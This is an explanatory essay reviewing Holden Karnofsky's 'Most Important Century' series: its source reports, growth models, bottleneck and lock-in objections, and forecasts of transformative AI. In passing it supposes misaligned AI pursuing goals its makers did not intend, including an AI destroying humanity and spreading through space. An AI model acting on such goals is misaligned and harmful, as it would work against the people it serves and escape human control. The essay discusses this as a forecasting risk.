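# Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series and how it has held up

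## What the series claims and where it came from

"The Most Important Century" is a series of posts Holden Karnofsky published in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that the twenty-first century could be the most important in human history. In his view, people may build AI systems that take over scientific research, and the resulting progress could within decades bring a world that most people would expect only after thousands of years, if ever.

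Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation. He co-founded GiveWell, which uses evidence to recommend charities, such as those that distribute bed nets against malaria. He then co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He has worked at the AI company Anthropic since January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president.

### The reports behind the posts

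Open Philanthropy was acting on the idea before anyone there had properly written down the case for it, so sceptics had nothing to read and criticise. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky described large decisions about money and talent that rested on "informal conversations, whiteboard-y stuff, Google Docs floating around".

To fix this, the organisation set up a research effort called Worldview Investigations. Its purpose, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, was to find the debatable views that drove Open Philanthropy's choice of causes, examine the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the view that AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. The work went slowly. A year later, Karnofsky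 explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the questions drew on several fields but didn't fit the methods of any, so each analyst had to learn several literatures without being an expert in them. The team narrowed its focus to one question, whether there was a strong case that such AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined the team in 2019 and later led it, recalled its hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The intended reader, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote, was a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff or their advisers, and who should be able either to come round to their views or to show them where they went wrong. Cold Takes' *Key sources for the "most important century" series* lists the main reports that came out of this:

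- Ajeya Cotra's draft report on biological anchors (2020) asked what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford it.
- Carlsmith's report on brain computation (2020), which fed into Cotra's, asked how much computing power it takes to match a human brain.
- Tom Davidson's report on semi-informative priors (2021) asked what probability a fairly simple mathematical framework gives to such AI by various dates.
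- David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) asked what path the world economy has followed over the very long run, and where that path might lead.
- A second report by Davidson (2021) asked whether advanced AI could drive explosive economic growth.
- Carlsmith's draft report on power-seeking AI (2021) asked which premises, taken together, would make AI a serious threat to human existence.

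Nothing in the list deals directly with "AI fast". Davidson's report on how quickly AI might go from moderate to overwhelming capability came later, so that part of the case was less developed than the rest when the series was published.

Open Philanthropy held the belief first and examined it afterwards, largely through its own staff, which is a reason for some caution. But Karnofsky wrote in advance that he would count it as a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's mind, and outside experts reviewed most of the key reports.

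Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he thought the reports were phenomenal, but that many were dense and technical, and that readers could not easily see how they fit together. He wrote the series to put the whole argument in one place.

In the acknowledgements on the series' Cold Takes summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky makes "few-to-no claims to originality" and credits years of discussion in the effective altruism and rationalist communities. He names Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano as the immediate source of much of his thinking, and Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky as general influences. Their agreement with the series is therefore weak evidence that it is right, because he and they did not reach the conclusion independently.

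### Publication

Karnofsky linked the opening post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 July 2021, as the series began. An introduction to the whole series, *The Most Important Century* (2021), followed there on 3 September, and a bibliographic entry for the summary page (2021) dates that page to 24 September. The moderators of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, reposted the series with his permission, one post every fourth day until they caught up. One reader later wrote under Karnofsky's roadmap on LessWrong that the posts had helped persuade them to become an AI alignment researcher.

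The series has eleven posts by Karnofsky's count, plus a guest post on why AI systems might end up with the wrong goals. The collected edition, *The Most Important Century*, adds seven appendices. Two of them, which he titled "weak point," discuss how complete automation has to be and whether AI could fix the long-run future in place.

### What "most important century" means

Karnofsky's roadmap, *"Most important century" series*, states the claim in two parts, and he says of the pair that there is "a good chance" they are true:

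1. During this century we will develop technologies that bring about a world where "humans as we know them" have stopped being the main force in events. We will get no later chance to influence how that change comes about.
2. Whatever takes our place (perhaps digital people, perhaps misaligned AI, perhaps something else) will build "highly stable civilizations" that fill the whole galaxy and last for billions of years. This century's transition could shape all of that.

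Digital people are hypothetical conscious people made of software. Misaligned AI pursues objectives that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Karnofsky says that many outcomes are possible and that people alive now can affect which one happens, but he takes no position on whether it would be good.

A supplementary post, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, gives rough odds on the condition that AI able to automate research arrives this century. Karnofsky puts at least a 50% chance on this being the most important century for humanity, and at least 25% on it being the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which requires enough of the future to become fixed this century. His forecast for transformative AI by 2100 was about two in three. If one treats the two kinds of AI as the same event, the unconditional odds are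 at least roughly one in three and one in six. Karnofsky disclaims any precision, but despite the series' title, his numbers don't commit him to thinking that this is probably the most important century. He was asking readers to take a substantial possibility seriously.

"Important" here means something close to leverage. Karnofsky argues in a footnote that people who live close to the transition have a better chance of steering it than people in earlier centuries did. Earlier centuries shaped the future too, and there would be no AI without the Scientific Revolution, but he says the effects of those earlier actions were chaotic and unpredictable. He also grants that other species may have their own most important centuries, and that for chimpanzees it may have been a century when humans were emerging.

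Karnofsky chose the phrase "most important century" largely as a wake-up call. He writes that if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now, the label would be wrong but the general idea would still be "importantly right". This makes the superlative almost impossible to test and not very interesting to argue about, so it is more useful to examine the two numbered parts.

### The argument in five steps

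The Cold Takes summary page sets out the case in this order:

1. The long-run future is radically unfamiliar. Enough technology could produce a lasting, galaxy-wide civilization, which might be a utopia, a dystopia or anything in between.
2. That future could come much sooner than people think, because AI that automates innovation could set off an explosion in productivity.
3. AI of the relevant kind looks likely to arrive this century.
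4. All this sounds too wild to take seriously, but there are independent reasons to think that we live in a wild time.
5. People alive today could therefore affect enormous numbers of future people, if they can work out which actions help. At present they are not ready.

The claim about this century requires the unfamiliar future, the speed-up and the date all to be right, so a reader who rejects any one of them need not accept it. The point about wildness answers people who would dismiss the conclusion before looking at the reasons, but it doesn't support any particular date. Karnofsky ends the series with a "call to vigilance" instead of a call to action, because many things people might do could just as easily make matters worse.

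### Transformative AI, PASTA and digital people

The forecast is about transformative AI, which Karnofsky defines in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He compares its impact to that of the Industrial Revolution, the Agricultural Revolution and the emergence of humans. He had been using the term since at least 2016. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper on how researchers should define the term, compares four existing definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. The comparison with past revolutions makes the definition more specific, but two people could still look at the same economy and disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

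PASTA, a more specific term, stands for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. It covers AI that can automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement", whether as one system or a collection. Karnofsky expected no single project to build it. He imagined many systems, each earning revenue in its own line of work, such as writing papers, checking them for errors or managing other systems. At some point, a set of them could do everything in research that used to need a human. He preferred the term to the more common "artificial general intelligence" because his argument requires only AI that can do research, not AI that can do everything.

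In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky illustrates where such research might lead by imagining a computer simulation of a particular person, living in a virtual environment and reacting to it just as that person would. He borrowed much of this from *Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a world of uploaded minds. Digital people could copy themselves, run faster or slower than we do, and live anywhere a computer can run. Whoever controlled their environment could also reset it, which is one way a society might become permanent. The argument doesn't depend on digital people, though, because Karnofsky expects similar results from any technology that can duplicate minds and give extreme control over what they experience.

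Karnofsky thinks digital people would be conscious, and relies on a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers. If one neuron in your brain were replaced with a device that fires in exactly the same way, you would notice nothing, because your brain would go on doing all the same things. Nor would you notice a change as the rest were replaced one by one. The argument shows fairly convincingly that a digital copy of a person would *report* being conscious, but whether the report would be true is harder to settle. Robert Long discusses Karnofsky's claim in *Digital people*, on the blog Experience Machines. The series as a whole depends on this claim less than one might expect, because unconscious copies could still do research and displace humans as the main force in world events. But whether the copies are conscious would affect how much we should care about what happens to them.

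### Why every view of the future looks wild

In the opening post, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky responds to the objection that his claim is too strange to believe. He says this strangeness was probably the biggest reason he doubted the claim for years. It seems very unlikely that we live at such a special time, and much more likely that the person announcing it has delusions of grandeur. His reply starts from the observations that humanity will probably be able to spread through the galaxy eventually and that no other life form seems to have done it yet.

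He then compares three views on a timeline of the galaxy. His own is that a productivity explosion by 2100 could soon lead to spacecraft that build settlements around other stars. At the speed of a fast existing spacecraft, settlers would take about 1.4 billion years to reach the edge of the Milky Way, which he considers far too long an estimate. Even that is short compared with the universe's age of about 13.8 billion years. People alive now would be at the very start of that period, in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated.

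The view Karnofsky calls conservative differs only in when all this happens, which might be in 500 years, or in 100,000 if civilizations stagnate and collapse several times first. On a chart covering billions of years, that difference is less than a pixel, and we are still among the first people who will ever live.

The sceptical position is that space settlement never happens. It may be impossible, or nobody may want it, or humans may destroy themselves first, although a misaligned AI that destroyed us might then spread through space in our place. Another species may already be out there and hiding, leaving the energy of every star we can see untouched. Karnofsky puts the combined probability of these possibilities above 50%. But he finds it wild to treat them as overwhelmingly likely, since this takes great confidence about the limits of technology or about everything our descendants will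 ever choose to do.

The argument uses "wild" in two senses. It describes our place in history in the first two positions, but the believer's certainty in the sceptical one. Someone who thinks that expansion will probably never happen, but wouldn't bet heavily on it, is not wildly confident, and by his own numbers Karnofsky is such a person. He also told 80,000 Hours that even if we stay on Earth forever, we live in a very brief period of exceptionally fast growth. That is odd too, but much less odd than founding a galactic civilization. The defensible conclusion is that there is a substantial chance we live near the beginning of something enormous. This is a weaker claim than the title, but it is enough to answer someone who dismisses the whole subject as absurd.

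Karnofsky also draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life when there are so many stars around which it might have arisen. He favours the answer that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord gave in 2018, that intelligent life is extremely rare. If so, our species has probably already taken the hardest steps towards a galactic civilization. He says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would count heavily against his view, because whatever had stopped those others from spreading would probably stop us too.

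None of this singles out the present century. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view "doesn't have the same urgency for our generation in particular". If the turning point were equally likely to fall in any century of a 100,000-year span, ours would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing it. The case for a higher probability has to rest entirely on what AI might do and when.

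## How automated research could lead to explosive growth and lock-in

Karnofsky expects a radically unfamiliar future within decades rather than 500 years because of a feedback loop in the economics of growth. That loop operated without AI for most of human history.

### The growth loop

People come up with ideas that let them produce more from the same land and tools. Before modern times, a society that produced more food raised more children. The bigger population then came up with ideas faster, and the cycle repeated.

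*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives a worked example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, so output doubles. Doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Output rises to 36, a ninefold increase, compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

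Ideas cause this acceleration because any number of people can use the same one. For example, many farmers can use the same ploughing method at once, even though only one can plough a given field at a time.

The loop broke when richer people stopped having more children, a change known as the demographic transition. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output made people richer instead of more numerous. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this can explain why growth in world output sped up over 10,000 years while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150.

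Karnofsky shows what would restore the loop using the Duplicator, an imaginary machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who walks in. In his version, the copies are adults with all the original's knowledge, and people can make as many as they can pay for. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented the gene-editing tool CRISPR, could run every experiment she has no time for, and other copies of her could take up physics. More importantly for growth, a society could once again turn output into people, without waiting two decades for them to grow up. He thinks the world economy, which has lately doubled every few decades, could then double every year or even every month.

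PASTA, AI that can do all the human work in research, would have the same effect. Output would fund more computers, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output further. The AI would only have to be about as good as the best human scientists and much cheaper to copy.

### A minimal formula

One equation captures the loop:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is the world's yearly output, a is a constant, and b measures how much growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. This rate stays the same if b is zero, which is ordinary exponential growth, and rises with the size of the economy if b is positive.

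It is unclear whether b is positive. The easiest discoveries tend to come first, so each new one may take more work. As Karnofsky says in a footnote, a growing population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

When b is positive, the equation has a strange solution. An economy that starts with growth rate g becomes infinite after 1/(b × g) years. With 2% growth and b = 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. For most of the century nothing looks very odd:

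| Years from now | Growth rate | Size of economy (today = 1) | Size with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 6 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7 |

Growth passes 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, only in year 93. The date also depends heavily on b, and is 200 years away if b = 0.25 but 50 years away if b = 1. Nobody knows what b would be in an economy where AI does the research, because no such economy has been observed.

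No economy can become infinite, so Karnofsky takes the result to mean that growth keeps getting faster until it hits a physical limit, such as the supply of energy or atoms. Roodman points out that inventions take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but still allows extremely large output. When he added natural resources to a version of the model, the boom used them up and output collapsed. The equation is therefore better evidence that such an economy would be unstable than that it would reach any particular end state.

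### Why steady growth cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky challenges the natural assumption that the economy will keep growing by a few per cent a year, as it has for as long as anyone remembers. He uses arithmetic adapted from the blog of the economist Robin Hanson.

At 2% annual growth, the economy doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8,200, or roughly 3 × 10^70, times its present size. Dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives about 5 × 10^69 atoms in the galaxy. Even at the speed of light, nobody could have left the galaxy by then, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20 years.

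Some readers objected that economic value isn't made of atoms, and that creative people might go on improving life without using more material. Karnofsky responded in a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The readers are right that the arithmetic is not a strict proof. But sustaining 2% growth forever would require an extraordinary amount of value per atom, so it seems safe to rule that out.

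We can infer very little about the present century from this limit, though. *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* reports a common reaction to the post: "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?" The reaction is fair, because the limit leaves room for about 80 more centuries of ordinary growth, and growth could also fade long before then. Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as the alternatives, and the arithmetic is equally compatible with all three. He thinks stagnation isn't the most likely, but his reason, that growth has accelerated over the long run, is a separate claim about history.

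### Does history show steady acceleration?

Roodman's report is the main support for that claim. He assembled estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019, when it grew from about $1.6 billion a year to $73.6 trillion. He fitted a model like the equation above to these estimates, adding random shocks to allow for events like the Black Death. Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years.

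The date deserves little weight, as Roodman himself suggests. He recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half when Roodman was writing. His own model fits modern history badly in places. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths the model generated from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than it predicts. The model also extends a trend from a time when the loop was intact. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky gave the broken loop as his reason for not expecting an explosion by default; he expects one only if AI repairs the loop.

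In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel doubts that there was a long trend of accelerating growth. He found very little support for the hypothesis that, from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. Most of the early data are close to guesswork. The population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a long acceleration.

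In a reply under the post, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, but argued that dropping them removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. A model that divides history into separate phases of steady growth needs more adjustable numbers to fit the same data. It also fits the period after 1500 very badly, because the growth rate kept rising during what should have been a steady phase.

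Garfinkel also tested a narrower claim than the explosion requires. He tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to size, which means b = 1, but any positive b eventually leads to infinity. Showing that b was positive but not 1 would change the timing, not the basic result. His objection to the data is more damaging because it applies to every value of b.

Karnofsky responds in *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, that a history of jumps could also point to an explosion. He cites a 2000 paper in which Hanson divided history into growth phases, each much faster than the last. If the pattern continued, the economy might double about every two weeks in the next phase. But this extrapolates from two or three transitions, and Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the next one to resemble them.

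A more conventional forecast, which Roodman describes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is that growth will instead settle at 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. He calls this reasonable, and set out to test it against the long record. History can show that growth rates have changed enormously before, but not whether AI will cause the next change. The case for that depends on whether AI could really close the loop.

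### The bottleneck objection

In October 2021, shortly after finishing the series, Karnofsky published *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, about what he thought was the series' weakest point. If AI could do 99% of the work of research, the remaining 1% might still hold everything back. For example, AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulators to approve them.

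If a project takes 100 days of work, done in order, and AI does 99 of those days' work instantly, the project still takes one day. That is 100 times faster, and no improvement in the AI can raise that limit while the last day's work stays at human speed. If 10 days stay at human speed, the limit is 10-fold, and if 30 do, it is about 3-fold.

A 1% remainder is less of a problem than Karnofsky's example suggests, because research at 100 times its present speed would still transform the world. Larger remainders matter much more. If we assume, very roughly, that economic growth rises in proportion to the speed of research, a 10-fold limit on the speedup would turn 2% growth into 20%, which doubles the economy about every four years. A 3-fold limit would give 6 or 7%, about the world economy's growth in its best years, which would be noticeable but not the most important event in history.

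The reason a step is slow also matters. If an experiment takes a month because cells take a month to grow, a laboratory can run thousands at once and learn a great deal in that month. But if a person has to approve each experiment, the number of people sets the limit, and the economy again cannot copy its most important input. Roodman describes the same effect in economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, where an input that matters enough can prevent explosive growth in the whole economy if it grows only at a fixed rate.

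Karnofsky concedes that his conclusions require extreme levels of automation, and that he never spelled out how each step of research could become fast or automatic. But he replies that the automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop and build ever better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. These would supply one another with energy, materials and computing power, and could grow explosively while schools and hospitals went on much as before.

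Christiano's comments on Garfinkel's post help show how a narrow sector could raise world growth. He imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. Once it makes up a tenth of the world economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual world growth, and a year or two later it adds about 10.

Growth theory also gives the reply some support. According to Cold Takes, most of the models that Davidson reviewed imply explosive growth if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods. Karnofsky thinks that automating research alone would probably be enough, and that growth would start to rise before automation was complete if automation advanced faster than it has in the past. But these results only show what would follow from full automation, and the objection disputes that full automation is achievable.

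One difficulty with Karnofsky's list of industries is that most of them depend on physical work. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that AI was advancing much faster in software than in robotics, and that taking the cap off a bottle might be among the hardest tasks to automate. He meant this as reassurance, since scientists don't depend much on opening bottles. But a self-expanding industry of mines, factories and solar farms needs many tasks like that. Focusing on a narrow set of industries avoids the bottlenecks of trust and regulation better than it avoids the bottleneck in robotics.

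His other answer is that a huge population of AI researchers would look for ways around each obstacle, for instance by simulating experiments instead of running them. This is plausible for some fields and much less so for others, because you can simulate a process accurately only if you already understand it fairly well, and many experiments are run to gain that understanding. How far thinking can replace experiments has to be measured field by field. Karnofsky told the podcast that bottlenecks were "the single best criticism" of his thesis and the one he would most like to look into further.

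### How a society might become permanent

Fast growth alone would support only the first part of the claim about this century, that humans as we know them stop being the main force in events. The second part, about civilizations that last for billions of years, also requires lock-in, meaning that key features of a society, such as who rules it, stay fixed indefinitely.

Plenty of emperors would have liked to keep things as they were forever. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, published in November 2021, asks what stopped them, and finds several causes that advanced technology could weaken or remove:

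- Rulers grow old and die, and much changes when power passes to someone else. Digital people need not age.
- New generations replace old ones and bring different values. A society without death might fill its territory and then hardly change its membership.
- No government can see or control everything that happens. Whoever runs the computers on which digital people live could come close.
- Droughts, shortages and other natural events upset plans. Advanced technology could prevent most of them.
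- Governments want to improve things. They may want this less once there is little left to discover.

Karnofsky relies on error correction to extend his argument from greater stability to stability lasting billions of years. Computers protect data by keeping several copies and repairing any that differ. Someone could protect a virtual society in a similar way, by resetting it whenever a forbidden change occurred.

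Karnofsky adds that an open society can become locked in at any time, while a locked-in society never goes back. Even if the chance of lock-in were only 0.1% a century, it would be about 63% over a thousand centuries. But that calculation assumes that open societies can't protect themselves, and it shows only that lock-in is likely eventually, not soon. Karnofsky's argument that it could happen this century depends on digital people who run so fast that a great deal of history fits into a few calendar years.

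Hanson (2021), in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, had already objected that competition would remain. A totalitarian government pays for spies and restricts news and conversation that its people need to do their jobs, so rivals that do neither will outgrow it. Digital people would do nearly all the work in Hanson's picture of the future, so resetting them would also erase everything they had learned about their current machines and customers, leaving the government with workers trained for an economy that no longer existed.

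In the comments, Karnofsky suggested limiting the loss by resetting the minds but keeping the results of their research. This would save the discoveries but lose skills that nobody has written down, which are much of what makes workers useful, so much of Hanson's objection still applies.

Hanson and Karnofsky are closer than they first appear. Hanson says he worries about a world government with no outside rivals, and about places that are much easier to defend than to attack. Karnofsky agrees that competition is the one source of change that technology seems unlikely to remove, but he thinks it might end anyway, for reasons close to Hanson's exceptions: one country might pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might prove very hard to attack. They disagree about how likely these situations are.

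One route to lock-in depends on explosive growth. Karnofsky writes that whoever built PASTA a few months before everyone else might gain the equivalent of several centuries in technology. If bottlenecks keep growth to 6 or 7%, a lead of a few months gives little advantage because rivals have time to catch up. So someone who accepts the bottleneck objection should also think lock-in is less likely.

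Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever features they choose. Competition might continue, predictably leading the hardest-working and most aggressive beings to fill the galaxy. Or the future might stay free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two outcomes. He argues that this century could be the most important of all time if it determines which of these happens, even if the result is lasting freedom.

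That makes the claim very hard to refute by pointing to any particular future, since all three count in its favour. The claim depends on *this* century being the one that decides, and the argument for that is thin. A free society could be locked in 500 years later, which would make that later century more important. Asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast for the odds of lock-in given transformative AI, Karnofsky offered "a quarter, a third, a half" and said he was making up the numbers.

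Even if lock-in were impossible, he argues, AI could still end the period in which humans run the world, and people alive now would still have the last chance to shape how that happened. The stakes would be smaller, because billions of unpredictable years would follow, but he thinks most of the spirit of the series would survive. He therefore considers lock-in the less serious of his two weak points. But if bottlenecks persist, advanced AI might not change the world very quickly or very much, and both parts of the claim would be doubtful.

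## How likely and how soon: the forecast and the record since 2021

The growth loop and lock-in matter to people alive today only if the AI that would cause them arrives soon. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

The odds for his two-part claim depend on two further steps, each with at least a 50% chance. Humans would soon have to stop being the main force in events, and whatever replaced them would have to be able to build a stable civilization across the galaxy. The first part of the claim therefore has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2, or about 33%, and both parts together have a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 17%. He gives the range as 15–30%.

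The two 50% estimates affect the answer as much as the date does. If each were 30%, the result would be 6%, and if each were 70%, it would be 33%. The hundreds of pages of reports Karnofsky was summarising deal almost entirely with the date.

### The objection from priors

Karnofsky himself raises the objection that any given century is very unlikely to be the most important one. If civilization lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, so one picked at random has less than a 1 in 10 million chance. He says this objection comes close to his biggest past reason for doubt.

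A probability chosen in this way, before looking at the specific evidence, is called a prior. To update it, you multiply the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. To reach that from a prior of 1 in 10 million, the evidence must be about 2.5 million times more likely if the claim is true. From 1 in 1,000, the prior Karnofsky prefers, it must be about 250 times more likely.

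The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the case about AI isn't strong enough evidence to overcome the very low prior chance that we live at one of the most influential times. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given sum directly at that time instead of investing it. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance favours its hypothesis by only about 3 to 1, and the case about AI rests on informal arguments.

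MacAskill also thinks the conclusion should make us suspicious of our reasoning. If you deal a pack of cards and they come up in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. People tend to overrate what is happening in front of them. His example is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

Karnofsky distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead people who did live in the most important century to conclude that they didn't. That is a good reply to someone who refuses to consider evidence, but MacAskill only asks for a great deal of it. So it matters more whether Karnofsky's higher prior is justified, and he gives three main reasons for it.

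The first is that we live very early. If we expect a galaxy-wide civilization to launch at some point in the next 100,000 years, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens. A 10% chance of a launch within the next 10,000 years gives the same figure. This prior assumes that the launch will happen, but a 50% chance that it never does would only halve it. It also assumes that the century of the launch is the most important one, which is a large part of what Karnofsky is trying to show.

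His second reason is that growth is unusually fast and can't stay this fast for more than about 80 more centuries. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his own view. He says that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls in our 10,000-year period. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is again 1 in 1,000 per century. The two men are therefore much closer than their starting figures suggest. But MacAskill points out that fast growth gives no reason to pick this century over one a few hundred years from now.

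The third reason does favour this century, because serious attempts to build AI began only in 1956. Davidson's report on semi-informative priors treats each year without success as a failed trial. After n failures, the simplest formula of this kind, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. After 65 failed years, it implies a better than even chance by 2100. Davidson uses a more cautious version because Laplace's rule absurdly implies a 50% chance of success in the first year. His best guesses for AI that can do everything humans can are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

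Raising 20% to Karnofsky's two in three takes evidence of only 8 to 1. Even without that evidence, 20% × 1/2 × 1/2 gives 5% for the full claim, 50 times his prior of 1 in 1,000. The objection from priors is therefore fairly weak against the date but much stronger against the two factors of 1/2, because they include the assumption that the century in which AI arrives also decides everything afterwards.

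Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds a different fault in MacAskill's calculation. If we don't know N, the number of people to come, the prior should be the average of 1/N over the possible values of N, not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose, counting centuries instead of people, that there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there will be a million. The average is about 900,000 centuries, which suggests a prior of 1 in 900,000. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most important of those remaining, so the prior is at least 10%.

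Mogensen's correction supports the view that our time is important because humanity might soon die out. It supports the first part of Karnofsky's claim, in which humans may lose their place, better than the second, which assumes billions of years of civilization.

MacAskill also argues, without relying on priors, that we should expect our descendants to be more influential than we are because they will probably know more. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done more good by leaving money to us than by spending it. But this argument works only if our descendants can still use what we leave them, and Karnofsky worries that they won't be able to. MacAskill accounts for that danger separately, as a reason to discount the future, so his measure of influence leaves out much of what Karnofsky means by importance.

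MacAskill has since changed his view considerably. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. In his informal comparison, forecasts based on how particular things work had done better on COVID, solar power and AI than forecasts based on broad historical trends. He added that the next decade is special because AI's share of the economy can go from tiny to large only once. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. He acknowledged that expert forecasters mostly don't share his new views.

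### One claim or two?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the series tends to conflate the claim that transformative AI is coming this century with the very different claim that this century is the most important. AI might cause a change as big as the Industrial Revolution, and several more changes of that size might follow before anything became permanent. How many follow could change the odds that this century is the most important by a factor of ten, while making little difference to what anyone should do now.

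Karnofsky replied that he gives the claims separate probabilities, and that AI might speed things up so much that as much would happen this century as in many ordinary ones. He kept the title because "extraordinarily important century" wouldn't convey to most readers how strong the claim is. The commenter still thought lock-in this century was less likely than Karnofsky did. Karnofsky said he didn't want his whole case to depend on lock-in, which is a good reason to discuss the claims separately.

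A longer critique on the forum argues that Karnofsky never defines "importance" in a way that lets readers compare centuries, and that critics therefore can't show precisely where he goes wrong. *Why this isn't the most important century* (2022) also finds the phrase "most important century" ambiguous, and argues that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far.

The two definitions in Karnofsky's supplementary Cold Takes post partly address this. Someone in 2101 could check whether humans still run the world, but not whether some later century will matter more.

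### Biological anchors

The forecast that most influenced Karnofsky's dates was Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors. He explains it in another post in the *Forecasting transformative AI* group. The method has four parts:

1. **Computation needed.** An AI model learns by trial and error, so the total depends on how big the model is and how much work each try takes. Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, which has roughly 100 trillion synapses. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that correspond to synapses. A try might take a second of thought, as in labelling a photograph, or months, as in writing a scientific paper.
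2. **The price of computation.** In 2021, training such a model on the longest tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Better hardware lowers the price every year.
3. **Spending.** As AI earns more, companies can afford larger training runs, perhaps eventually costing $1 trillion or more.
4. **Algorithmic progress.** Better training methods achieve the same result with less computation.

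Cotra's estimated date for transformative AI is when the cost of training it falls to what companies can spend. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra averaged several estimates. The highest is the number of computations performed by all animal brains in the history of evolution.

Reviewers found the length of each try the most contentious part. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can produce an essay, which seems like a long task, by repeating that short one. If research can be broken up in the same way, the computation needed falls enormously.

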